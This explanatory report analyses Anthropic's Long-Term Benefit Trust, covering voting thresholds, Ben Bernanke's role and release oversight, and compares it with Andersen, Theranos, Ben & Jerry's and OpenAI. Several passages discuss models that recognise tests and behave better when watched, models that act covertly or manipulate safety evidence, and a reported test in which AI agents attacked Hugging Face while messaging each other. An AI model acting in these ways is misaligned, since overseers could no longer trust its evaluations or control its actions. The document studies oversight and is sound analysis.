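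It is also uncertain where the rule is written down. The lawyers wrote in 2023 that the certificate of incorporation and the trust agreement had the same amendment procedures. But when loops read the certificate three years later, shortly before the share sale, it had no provision letting other shareholders override the Trust. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders consented. Any power to override the trustees was therefore probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

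### A worked example

Suppose that ending the Trust takes 85% of all votes, and that the founders' 50.1% counts towards the total. The founders could then block the change, because everyone else together has only 49.9%. To pass it, they would need another 34.9 percentage points from the Class A shareholders, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

The founders each own about 240 million of those Class A shares, or nearly 1.7 billion in total. That is about 9% of the company and a somewhat larger part of the Class A votes, since Class N shares don't vote. If they held a tenth of the Class A votes, they would have about 55% of all votes and would need about two thirds of the votes held by everyone else. Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which could reduce that fraction slightly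 further. As the founders give their shares away, the fraction they need will move back towards 70%, unless they keep the right to vote the donated shares.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. A proposal with 80% support among Class A shareholders would then get 80% of the total vote and fail.

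| Situation, if the threshold is 85% | Class A support needed to end the Trust |
|---|---|
| Founders vote the Class F share in favour | About 70% |
| Founders vote it against | Impossible |
| Founders cannot agree, so it follows the Class A vote | 85% |
| The Class F share does not count towards the threshold | 85% |

The last row matters because the founders' 50.1% applies to matters that go to shareholders generally, and a vote on the Trust might follow separate rules. If it did, the founders could not protect the Trust on their own. With about a tenth of the Class A votes, they would need allies with at least another 5% to block a proposal.

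If the Class F share does count, the Trust is very well protected from outside investors. A hedge fund that wanted faster growth could not remove the Trust without the founders' support, however many Class A shares it bought. The Trust is less protected from the founders, who run the company it is supposed to oversee. To remove it, they would still have to win over most of the other shareholders, and holders of about 30% of the Class A votes could stop them.

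### Can the founders and employees overrule the Trust?

If Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support, they have a much easier way to do it than winning 70% of the Class A votes. If the trustees had the board dismiss Dario Amodei and the staff sided with him, the founders and employees might then be able to reverse the decision or take away the Trust's powers.

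The claim seems to depend on the Class E stock that Anthropic issues to its employees. Anthropic states on the cover of the prospectus that this stock votes "only on certain limited matters", without listing them. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the stock would break ties on some corporate issues. If changes to the Trust are among the matters on which the stock votes, the employees' agreement could replace the trustees' consent.

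That is hard to reconcile with a simple 85% threshold. Class E stock adds nothing to the general vote, and employees who also own Class A shares are very unlikely to hold 70% of them. Both reports could be right if Anthropic has separate procedures for different kinds of change, or if the 85% figure comes from terms it replaced before the share sale. Mowshowitz had the full prospectus, so his reading deserves more weight than the older figure, but it is one commentator's summary of a complicated document.

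The trustees would have to consider how Anthropic's employees would react before trying to replace the chief executive, whatever the Class E stock allows. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, but their revolt helped bring Altman back as chief executive.

### After the founders

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone.

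This is probably too strong, because the trustees would still have no authority over management and no general vote. Class A shareholders would presumably elect the other three directors and decide general matters alone. But a group of founders would no longer hold a majority of the general vote, and the four directors chosen by the Trust would face less organised opposition. The Trust would also lose the founders' protection. If the threshold is 85%, investors with 85% of the Class A votes could then end the Trust without anyone else's consent.

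## Can a former central banker improve decisions about AI safety?

Bernanke's experience could help the trustees judge whether Anthropic runs its safety checks properly, but it prepares him much less well to judge whether a particular model is safe. No public report links him to a decision about any model since he joined in July 2026, so the main evidence of whether he can help is his record at the Federal Reserve.

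He also has little time to act, because Anthropic's managers usually decide whether to release a model before the trustees have any formal role.

### From test results to launch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The current version took effect on 8 July, the day before Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover all released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

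Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks some outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the trustees, along with their decision and the internal comments.

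The trustees receive the final assessment after Dario Amodei has approved it, though they may know much of its content by then. Since 29 April, the policy has required Anthropic to brief them regularly on training, tests and safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) also reported that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety.

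In September 2026, for example, while Bernanke was a trustee, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

In the *System Card* (2026) released with the model to describe its tests and risks, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined how much the model could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of that risk.

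Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The estimate went from very low to low after incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain about how models behave.

This release came between two Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves such releases, but the policy does not separately require that the trustees be notified of each one. The trustees depend on their briefings, what they hear at board meetings and their own questions. If Bernanke had doubts about the biology result, he needed to raise them before 1 September, while staff were still interpreting the tests.

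### When the trustees must approve

The trustees have a stronger role when Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what other developers are already creating. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. For example, suppose a competitor has released a model that can help people attack power grids, and Anthropic's next model can do the same. Anthropic might accept that the total danger is high but argue that its own model adds little.

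This is close to a veto, which the trustees otherwise lack. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, presents it as a commitment for special cases. Someone must first decide that the argument played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The board can also change the policy, and need only consult the trustees first.

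An economist is well prepared to assess a developer's claim that its own model adds little to the total risk. Every developer can make that claim, and if they all go ahead for that reason, the total keeps rising. Before 2008, a bank could have said much the same about its own risky mortgages. Bernanke spent years dealing with the crisis that followed, and he would probably want to know what Anthropic thinks will happen if every competitor reasons the same way.

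### Advice is faster than replacement

For most releases, the trustees can only try to change the minds of managers or directors. Their options take very different amounts of time.

| What the trustees can do | Rough time needed | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Question managers or ask for test results | Hours or days | Managers may delay it if persuaded |
| Advise the board | Days | Directors may order a delay if persuaded |
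| Withhold approval of a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk | Days | Anthropic would break its own policy by going ahead |
| Request an outside review of a Risk Report | About five weeks | The findings may arrive after the launch |
| Replace directors | Weeks or months | The new directors could order a delay |

Replacing directors is slow, as the long vacancy after Jay Kreps's resignation shows. Dismissing them over a single launch could also turn investors against the Trust, and a large enough majority of investors can end it, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

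Since April, the trustees have been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the trustees receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time Anthropic may already have released the model.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that covers the danger that its models could automate research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. A review like this can correct mistakes before a later release, and it gives trustees without technical training a second opinion to compare with management's.

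Advice takes much less time, since a trustee can call a manager the day he hears of a problem. The manager does not have to listen, but the trustees' power over the board gives him a reason to.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, three months before Bernanke joined, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let selected organisations fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable tools. The Financial Times reported, citing one person close to the talks, that trustees had encouraged the limited release. It is the only release in which trustees reportedly played a part.

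At the time, the trustees could do little except persuade, because their appointees were still a minority of the board. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, the appointees became a majority on 14 April, a week after Bessent and Powell summoned the banks over Mythos. The trustees gained the right to request an outside review two weeks later. If the Financial Times's source is right, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar helped shape a major safety decision through advice alone, and none of them was a cybersecurity specialist by profession.

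The evidence is thin, though. It comes from a single unnamed person. Trustees who "encouraged" the limited release may have changed the managers' minds or simply approved of an existing plan. Anthropic also kept its strictest limits for only about two months. In June it opened the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The trustees' view of that step is not publicly known.

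Bernanke might have had something to add in April, when part of the decision was who should get a dangerous tool first and banks had a great deal to lose. The banks at the Treasury meeting were all very large, but smaller banks often use the same software and have fewer people to fix it. A former Fed chair would know this and could have asked whether regulators and smaller banks had enough warning. But he would have had to rely on the engineers to judge how dangerous the model was.

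### Since July 2026

The trustees' best-documented decision since Bernanke joined was to appoint Christopher Stubbs in October, which did not concern a model. They could have requested an outside review when Anthropic published a Risk Report in August, but did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that in their place he would at least request one next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put outside review first among three things that could settle the doubts it raised.

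Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but a company's own AI model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer. Bank supervisors are familiar with a similar problem. Large banks use their own risk models to help calculate how much capital they need, and they benefit when the resulting figure is low.

Bernanke had been a trustee for only about a month, which may explain why he did not press for a review. It would be harder to explain if the trustees let the next report pass without pressing for one.

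The safety policy has not changed in his time either. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the 8 July version as current.

### Lessons from the bank stress tests

The best evidence in Bernanke's favour is the set of stress tests US regulators ran on the largest banks in early 2009, when he chaired the Fed. Investors did not know which banks could survive a deeper recession. Supervisors estimated how much each bank would lose in one and compared the loss with its capital. Banks that fell short had to raise more, and the regulators published the result for each bank. Many economists think this helped end the panic.

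Bernanke shares the credit for the bank stress tests with others, especially at the Treasury, which had promised capital to banks that could not raise it from investors. Parts of the method could be useful at Anthropic. Supervisors chose the scenario, so no bank could pick a mild one, and everyone knew beforehand what would happen if a bank did badly.

Anthropic sets its own danger thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old one covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, while the new one covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in August that its models might significantly help such people, but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold.

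Anthropic said the change would better track the relevant danger, and that may be right. A bank supervisor would still want to know why a firm had changed a limit that its products were approaching, and could ask without any training in biology.

Other recent events raise similar questions. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, out of its pre-release tests. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had left its filters against biological weapons off for 133 million chats involving contractors. Someone who has run a supervisory agency would know to ask who approved each decision, why, and who has checked it.

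### What the Fed missed

Bernanke's record before the 2008 crisis counts against him. The Fed supervised several of the largest US banks and had examiners working inside them, yet it let them hold too little capital against their mortgage investments. It also failed to foresee how far losses on risky mortgages would spread. Much of the risky lending had already happened when he became chair in 2006, but he was in charge for more than two years before the crisis peaked.

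As chair, he had legal authority over these banks, access to their confidential records and a large staff of economists and examiners. A trustee has much less of all three. If the Fed noticed the danger too late even with those advantages, a trustee who relies on briefings from management could easily miss a problem at Anthropic.

People who have lived through such a failure are plausibly more suspicious of reassuring forecasts, and a defender of the appointment could cite this in reply. But it is only a weak reason to choose Bernanke, because thousands of other officials and bankers lived through the same crisis.

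The stress tests also came after everyone knew there was a crisis. Before 2008, the Fed's supervisors needed to notice a danger that most people had missed, which is closer to what Anthropic wants from its trustees. On balance, Bernanke's record suggests that he would be more useful in responding to a serious incident than in preventing one.

### Models that hide their aims

Central bankers have no experience of judging whether an AI model hides its aims. Banks do mislead their supervisors, for example by selling risky assets just before a reporting date and buying them back later, but an examiner can trace a loan to the borrower and find out whether the borrower is paying. Researchers cannot yet reliably read an AI model's aims from the billions of numbers that make it up. They rely heavily on tests of its behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

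In the August report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that its models may notice tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than it believes. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Bernanke did not have this problem with the statistics he used at the Fed, which contained errors but did not change because he was looking at them.

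A former central banker could still help test the logic of an assessment. Anthropic concludes that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It bases this on four arguments from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. The arguments from the training experiments and the training analysis support only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

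Suppose each of the four kinds of evidence would miss a hidden aim one time in five. If they failed independently, all four would miss it only once in 625 cases (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). But if all four depend on the model behaving naturally when researchers watch it, a model that recognises tests could make them all fail at once, and the chance of missing the aim would stay close to one in five.

Many mortgage investments failed in 2008 for a related reason. Investors had assumed that house prices would not fall in many regions at once. Bernanke would be well placed to ask how far Anthropic's four arguments depend on each other, but he would need a researcher to answer it.

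### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more specialised for these decisions and can halt a release directly. When directors of OpenAI's commercial arm decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, according to the Delaware attorney general's statement in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' profits.

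The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in court that it has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee formally requested a delay twice. Its requests for more data also delayed models on many other occasions, and the company did not push back. Outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in, so they cannot tell whether the delays made any model safer. But this is more intervention than anyone has documented by Anthropic's Trust.

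Most members of the committee were not AI researchers when it took its current form in 2024. Besides Kolter, The Decoder listed Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee's record suggests that a mixed group can delay models, at least when an AI researcher chairs it.

Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, after the delays that Kolter described. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He is also a former trustee of Anthropic.

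Christiano attends the commercial arm's board meetings only as a nonvoting observer. This fits OpenAI's commitment to Delaware that the committee's chair and at least one other director of the nonprofit would not sit on that board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of the committee's power over releases. During an OpenAI test, about 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not understand the significance. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

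Halting a release could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. The committee can also demand other precautions, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

Both kinds of expertise might have helped, but only if the experts had heard about what was happening. An alignment researcher might have understood in May what the messages meant. By late June, an experienced supervisor without technical training could have asked why the evaluation was still running.

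### Does the Trust need an alignment researcher?

Mowshowitz means it as a criticism when he describes the Trust as a body for good governance. Such a body can check that directors are competent and independent and that managers follow their own rules. A safety body also has to decide whether the company's technical arguments are good enough. In October the Trust had no specialist in AI safety, although Anthropic lists that first among the expertise it wants.

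Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in the prospectus and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. If he is right, the trustees need to be able to tell when management understates a risk. Bernanke might not notice when a confident answer is wrong, though he would probably notice an evasive one.

Anthropic argues for a mixed group on the grounds that AI will affect much more than technology and business. When Cuéllar joined, it cited AI's consequences for global health, international security and society. A Trust made up only of alignment researchers could overlook how even an aligned model might harm hospitals or banks. The alarm over Mythos concerned this kind of risk, since regulators feared what people would do with the model, not that it had aims of its own.

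Stubbs's appointment partly answers the criticism. He is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he was the first project scientist of what is now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. According to Kahn, he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when models give different answers to the same question.

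After decades of separating faint signals from instrument errors, Stubbs should be good at asking whether a safety test measures what it is supposed to measure. But unlike a telescope, an AI model may adjust its behavior to pass a test, and neither Stubbs nor Bernanke is an alignment researcher.

The trustees can also rely on outside experts. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and they may not have a financial interest in the company. With a good reviewer, Bernanke could read the reviewer's criticism and Anthropic's reply and decide which was more convincing, rather than having to detect a hidden aim himself. A Fed chair does much the same when economists disagree about a forecast.

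A review can help only if the trustees ask for one, which they did not do in August. Competent reviewers may also disagree on a technical point, leaving a layperson with little basis for choosing between them except their reputations. An alignment researcher on the Trust could tell the other trustees when to ask for a review and which parts of it to take seriously. The trustees could add one without replacing anyone, because they still had an empty seat in late October, and Bernanke has a say in who fills it.

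## What happened when other companies brought in regulators and eminent outsiders?

Before Bernanke, another former Fed chair helped oversee a private company. In February 2002 Paul Volcker, who ran the Fed from 1979 to 1987, took charge of an independent board at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed within months. Theranos, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also gave outsiders a prominent role and ended up in trouble, each for a different reason. Failures attract more attention than boards that do their job, so these cases show what can go wrong better than they show how often it does. Studies of thousands of companies fill part of that gap, though much of the evidence comes from regulated industries.

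### Paul Volcker at Arthur Andersen

Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had audited Enron for more than ten years. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after misleading investors about its debts and profits. Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, but the company pays the auditors. Andersen also sold consulting services to companies it audited, so a strict auditor could lose the firm a valuable customer.

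On 3 February 2002, Andersen named Volcker to head a board that would help it change its audit practices, according to CNNMoney's *Volcker to advise Andersen* (2002). The firm also promised to stop designing financial information systems and doing internal audits for the listed American companies it audited. Some reporters suspected a publicity exercise.

Volcker's two colleagues were Charles Bowsher, who chaired the body that oversaw the accounting profession, and Roy Vagelos, a retired head of the drug company Merck. Each received $50,000 plus $1,000 per meeting, while Volcker took no pay, according to Accounting Today's *Volcker Picks Two for Andersen Oversight Board* (2002). The board had relevant expertise. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) shows that Bowsher had been a partner at Andersen from 1971 to 1981.

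The board's power was less certain. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, said it would have wide authority to change how the firm did business, according to AccessWDUN's *Arthur Andersen hiring former Fed chairman for oversight board* (2002). In an interview the following month, PBS's *Newsmaker Paul Volcker*, Volcker described an "understanding" that Andersen would do what he and his colleagues told it to. He added that they had not conducted an independent internal investigation, because they wanted to look forward. The board apparently had nothing like the trustees' Class T stock, which would have let it replace Andersen's leaders itself.

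By 12 March, the board had proposed changes that went well beyond Andersen's own reforms. It called for the firm to separate auditing from consulting completely, with no shared partners or revenue, according to Accounting Today's *Volcker Calls for Andersen to Split Auditing, Consulting Services* (2002). It also wanted audit partners to rotate at least every five years, which makes it harder for them to grow too close to the clients they audit.

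Two days later, the Justice Department made public an indictment accusing Andersen of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. Ernst & Young and Deloitte both declined to merge with Andersen, according to Accounting Today's *Volcker To Press Accounting Reform Even if Andersen Falls* (2002). Companies hire an auditor mainly for a signature that investors trust, and fewer and fewer of them wanted Andersen's.

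On 22 March, with clients and overseas partnerships leaving, Volcker proposed that a seven-man board take control of Andersen, CNNMoney (2002) reported. He would lead the board, replace the top managers and rebuild the firm around auditing. He said this could succeed only if the government dropped the indictment and Andersen's liability for Enron was capped, according to Fox News' *Former Fed Chief Offers Overhaul Plan for Andersen*. He also needed a "critical mass" of senior partners to commit themselves, Accounting Today's *Oversight Board Proposes Takeover of Andersen* (2002) reported. Andersen backed the plan. But about 60% of its partners worked outside the core auditing business, according to CRN's *Battered Andersen Backs Volcker Split-Up Plan*, so Volcker was asking many of the firm's owners to accept the sale or break-up of their own divisions.

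The Justice Department went ahead with the case. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing was left of the firm. Volcker called the effort "a dream, like Don Quixote" in an interview quoted in Investment Executive's *Volcker seen as top choice to lead U.S. accounting board*.

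Within six weeks Volcker had demanded a much deeper reform than Andersen had offered in February, and the firm's managers accepted it. This supports the argument that a company that recruits a famous outsider for appearances may get more supervision than it planned. But Volcker arrived after the shredding, and the firm's survival depended on prosecutors, clients and partners whom he could only try to persuade.

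Bernanke joined Anthropic before any comparable disaster, and he and his colleagues have legal power over most of the board. But if one of Anthropic's models caused serious harm, he might be in much the same position as Volcker. The trustees could replace directors within weeks or months, but customers could leave in days, and a prosecutor would not need to consult the Trust.

Volcker could not save his client, but Congress enacted ideas like his in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and set up a public body to oversee auditors. A year after trying to reform the firm from the inside, Volcker (2003) told the Senate that voluntary reform and professional self-regulation had been "weak and ineffective" and that the need for legislation had become clear.

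### The board of Theranos

Theranos was a Californian company that claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, assembled a board that at various times included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of defence, William Perry, and two former senators, Sam Nunn and Bill Frist. Frist had been a heart surgeon, but the five had very little experience of laboratory testing between them.

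In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran only a small fraction of its tests on its own device, and that some employees doubted the device's accuracy. By then the company had raised more than $700 million. It closed in 2018, and in January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

Shultz's grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, had earlier told him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz, a director, believed Holmes. Shultz had run the State Department and the Treasury, but he had not learned in either job how to tell whether a blood test works. Holmes also held nearly all the votes, so a director who suspected her could not have outvoted her.

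Like the Theranos directors, Bernanke would struggle to judge a technical claim that managers make with confidence. But outsiders can check far more of Anthropic's claims. Millions of people use its released models and independent organisations test them, whereas Theranos kept its device away from almost everyone who could have exposed it. The comparison is more worrying for models that Anthropic uses internally and has not released, because the trustees rely mostly on what the company tells them about those models.

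Theranos was an extreme case, but independent directors often know little about the business they oversee, even in banking. Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Boards of Banks*, studied banks in 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that directors were highly independent but had limited earlier experience of banking, and that American banks lagged behind foreign ones in such experience. One likely reason is that people who know an industry well have usually worked in it and kept ties to it, so a company that insists on independence excludes many experts.

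### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, gave its outsiders much stronger legal protection. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to let the subsidiary keep an independent board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement. Nine of the eleven seats belonged to directors who chose one another and their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. They were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

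Jesse Fried is a law professor at Harvard, where Idan Reiter is a doctoral candidate. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. That is a reason for some caution about their harsher judgements of the directors, although court filings and press reports document the main events.

For two decades the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The directors say that in 2008 the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open after they objected that closing it would go against the social mission.

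In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's directors decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. The company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream there and in Israel. The announcement also said that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this sentence against the directors' wishes, which he could do because the staff who ran the website worked for him.

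At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's main fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Fried and Reiter put the initial fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Neither figure isolates the cost of the boycott, because Unilever published disappointing results around the same time.

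The directors lost in the end. In June 2022, Unilever settled a lawsuit with Zinger, whose licence had been about to expire, by giving him ownership of everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever only after the sale had closed.

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025. The new parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited directors on Ben & Jerry's independent board to nine years, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

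The directors' legal protection was therefore less useful than it looked. Unilever could not dismiss them, but it controlled the staff, the money and the contracts, and it used these to defeat their decision. Anthropic's managers have the same kind of everyday control. But the trustees can respond by changing the board above those managers, while the directors of Ben & Jerry's could not change Unilever's board. The trustees may have to act quickly, because according to Fried and Reiter, the certificate of incorporation in force this spring entitled the Trust to only five days' notice of certain major transactions.

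### Five days at OpenAI

Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit had full control of the commercial arm in November 2023, including the right to dismiss its chief executive. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND.

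On Friday 17 November, the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter, who reconstruct the episode from press reports, think worries about safety were at least part of the reason but concede that the directors may have had other reasons.

Microsoft, which owned 49% of the commercial arm, learned of the decision only moments beforehand. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

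By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever signed it too, as did Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive three days earlier. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned, and of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever and Murati later left to start their own companies.

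OpenAI's directors almost certainly had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they had to reinstate him because almost everyone who could build the company's models was ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Anthropic's researchers could also easily find work elsewhere if its board dismissed Dario Amodei, since Amazon and Google develop AI too.

A former central banker might have handled the announcement of Sam Altman's firing better. OpenAI's directors gave the public one vague sentence about their reasons, and employees and investors had to guess the rest. Central bankers regularly make unpopular decisions, and they know that explaining one badly can start a panic. Bernanke introduced regular press conferences at the Fed in 2011 partly to make its reasoning clearer. A fuller explanation might not have kept OpenAI's directors on the board, but it would have given the staff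 something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

### Guardians nobody can dismiss

Fried and Reiter generalize from Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI about "guardians", people who choose their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' profits. Many companies have an owner with a purpose beyond profit, but Fried and Reiter have found only three that took investors' money and had a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests from the start.

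| Company | Who protects the mission | Conflict with investors |
|---|---|---|
| Patagonia, Bosch, Mozilla | A trust or a foundation | None, because there are no outside investors |
| Hershey, Novo Nordisk | A trust or a foundation | Minor, because the mission largely fits investors' interests |
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors | Severe; the owner had no agreed way to remove them |
| OpenAI | Directors of the nonprofit | Severe; investors cannot remove them |
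| Anthropic | Trustees, through the directors they elect | Severe; a large enough majority of shareholders can end the Trust |

Critics usually worry that the guardians of a company's mission will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff's goodwill. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward progress towards it. Guardians may then harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Ben & Jerry's ice cream continued to be sold in the territories where the directors had tried to end sales. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while some of the researchers most concerned about safety left.

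Two failures among three companies is too small a sample to estimate the chance of another. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for twenty years before it broke down. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be now if its directors had left Altman alone, and Fried and Reiter say only that the company "may well" have become less safe. The directors' successors kept considerable powers and, according to Zico Kolter's testimony, have used them to delay models.

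The Federal Reserve is a useful counterexample, though it is a public body, not a company. Congress gave its governors fourteen-year terms because presidents might otherwise press them for low interest rates before an election. So Bernanke has already held a job from which the people affected by his decisions could not easily remove him. But the Fed's main goals are stable prices and high employment, and anyone can look up the monthly figures for both. The long-term benefit of humanity has no such figure, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell a principled trustee from a mistaken one.

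### Would trustees who can be dismissed give in?

Anthropic calls the shareholders' power to end the Trust a failsafe. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and consider it the main reason Anthropic is less likely than OpenAI to have a crisis of this kind. They expect it to work mostly as a deterrent. Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike what the guardians are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off".

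This could also keep the Trust from preventing a disaster. Suppose Anthropic's trustees want the board to delay a dangerous model for three months, and the delay would cut the company's market value by 5%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, shareholders would lose $75 billion. Most of the people the delay protected would own no shares. Shareholders would have the strongest reason to end the Trust when its caution cost them most, and trustees who knew this might not ask for the delay.

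Fried and Reiter accept part of this objection. They write that the switch makes Anthropic's guardians more likely to do too little. But they doubt that investors would use it if humanity were actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention.

This reply works best when everyone can see the danger. Before a disaster the evidence is usually disputed, and the trustees may know things they cannot publish, such as how a model helped testers design a weapon. Shareholders would then have to decide whether to accept a sure loss because of a warning they could not check. Many would believe that the trustees were overreacting.

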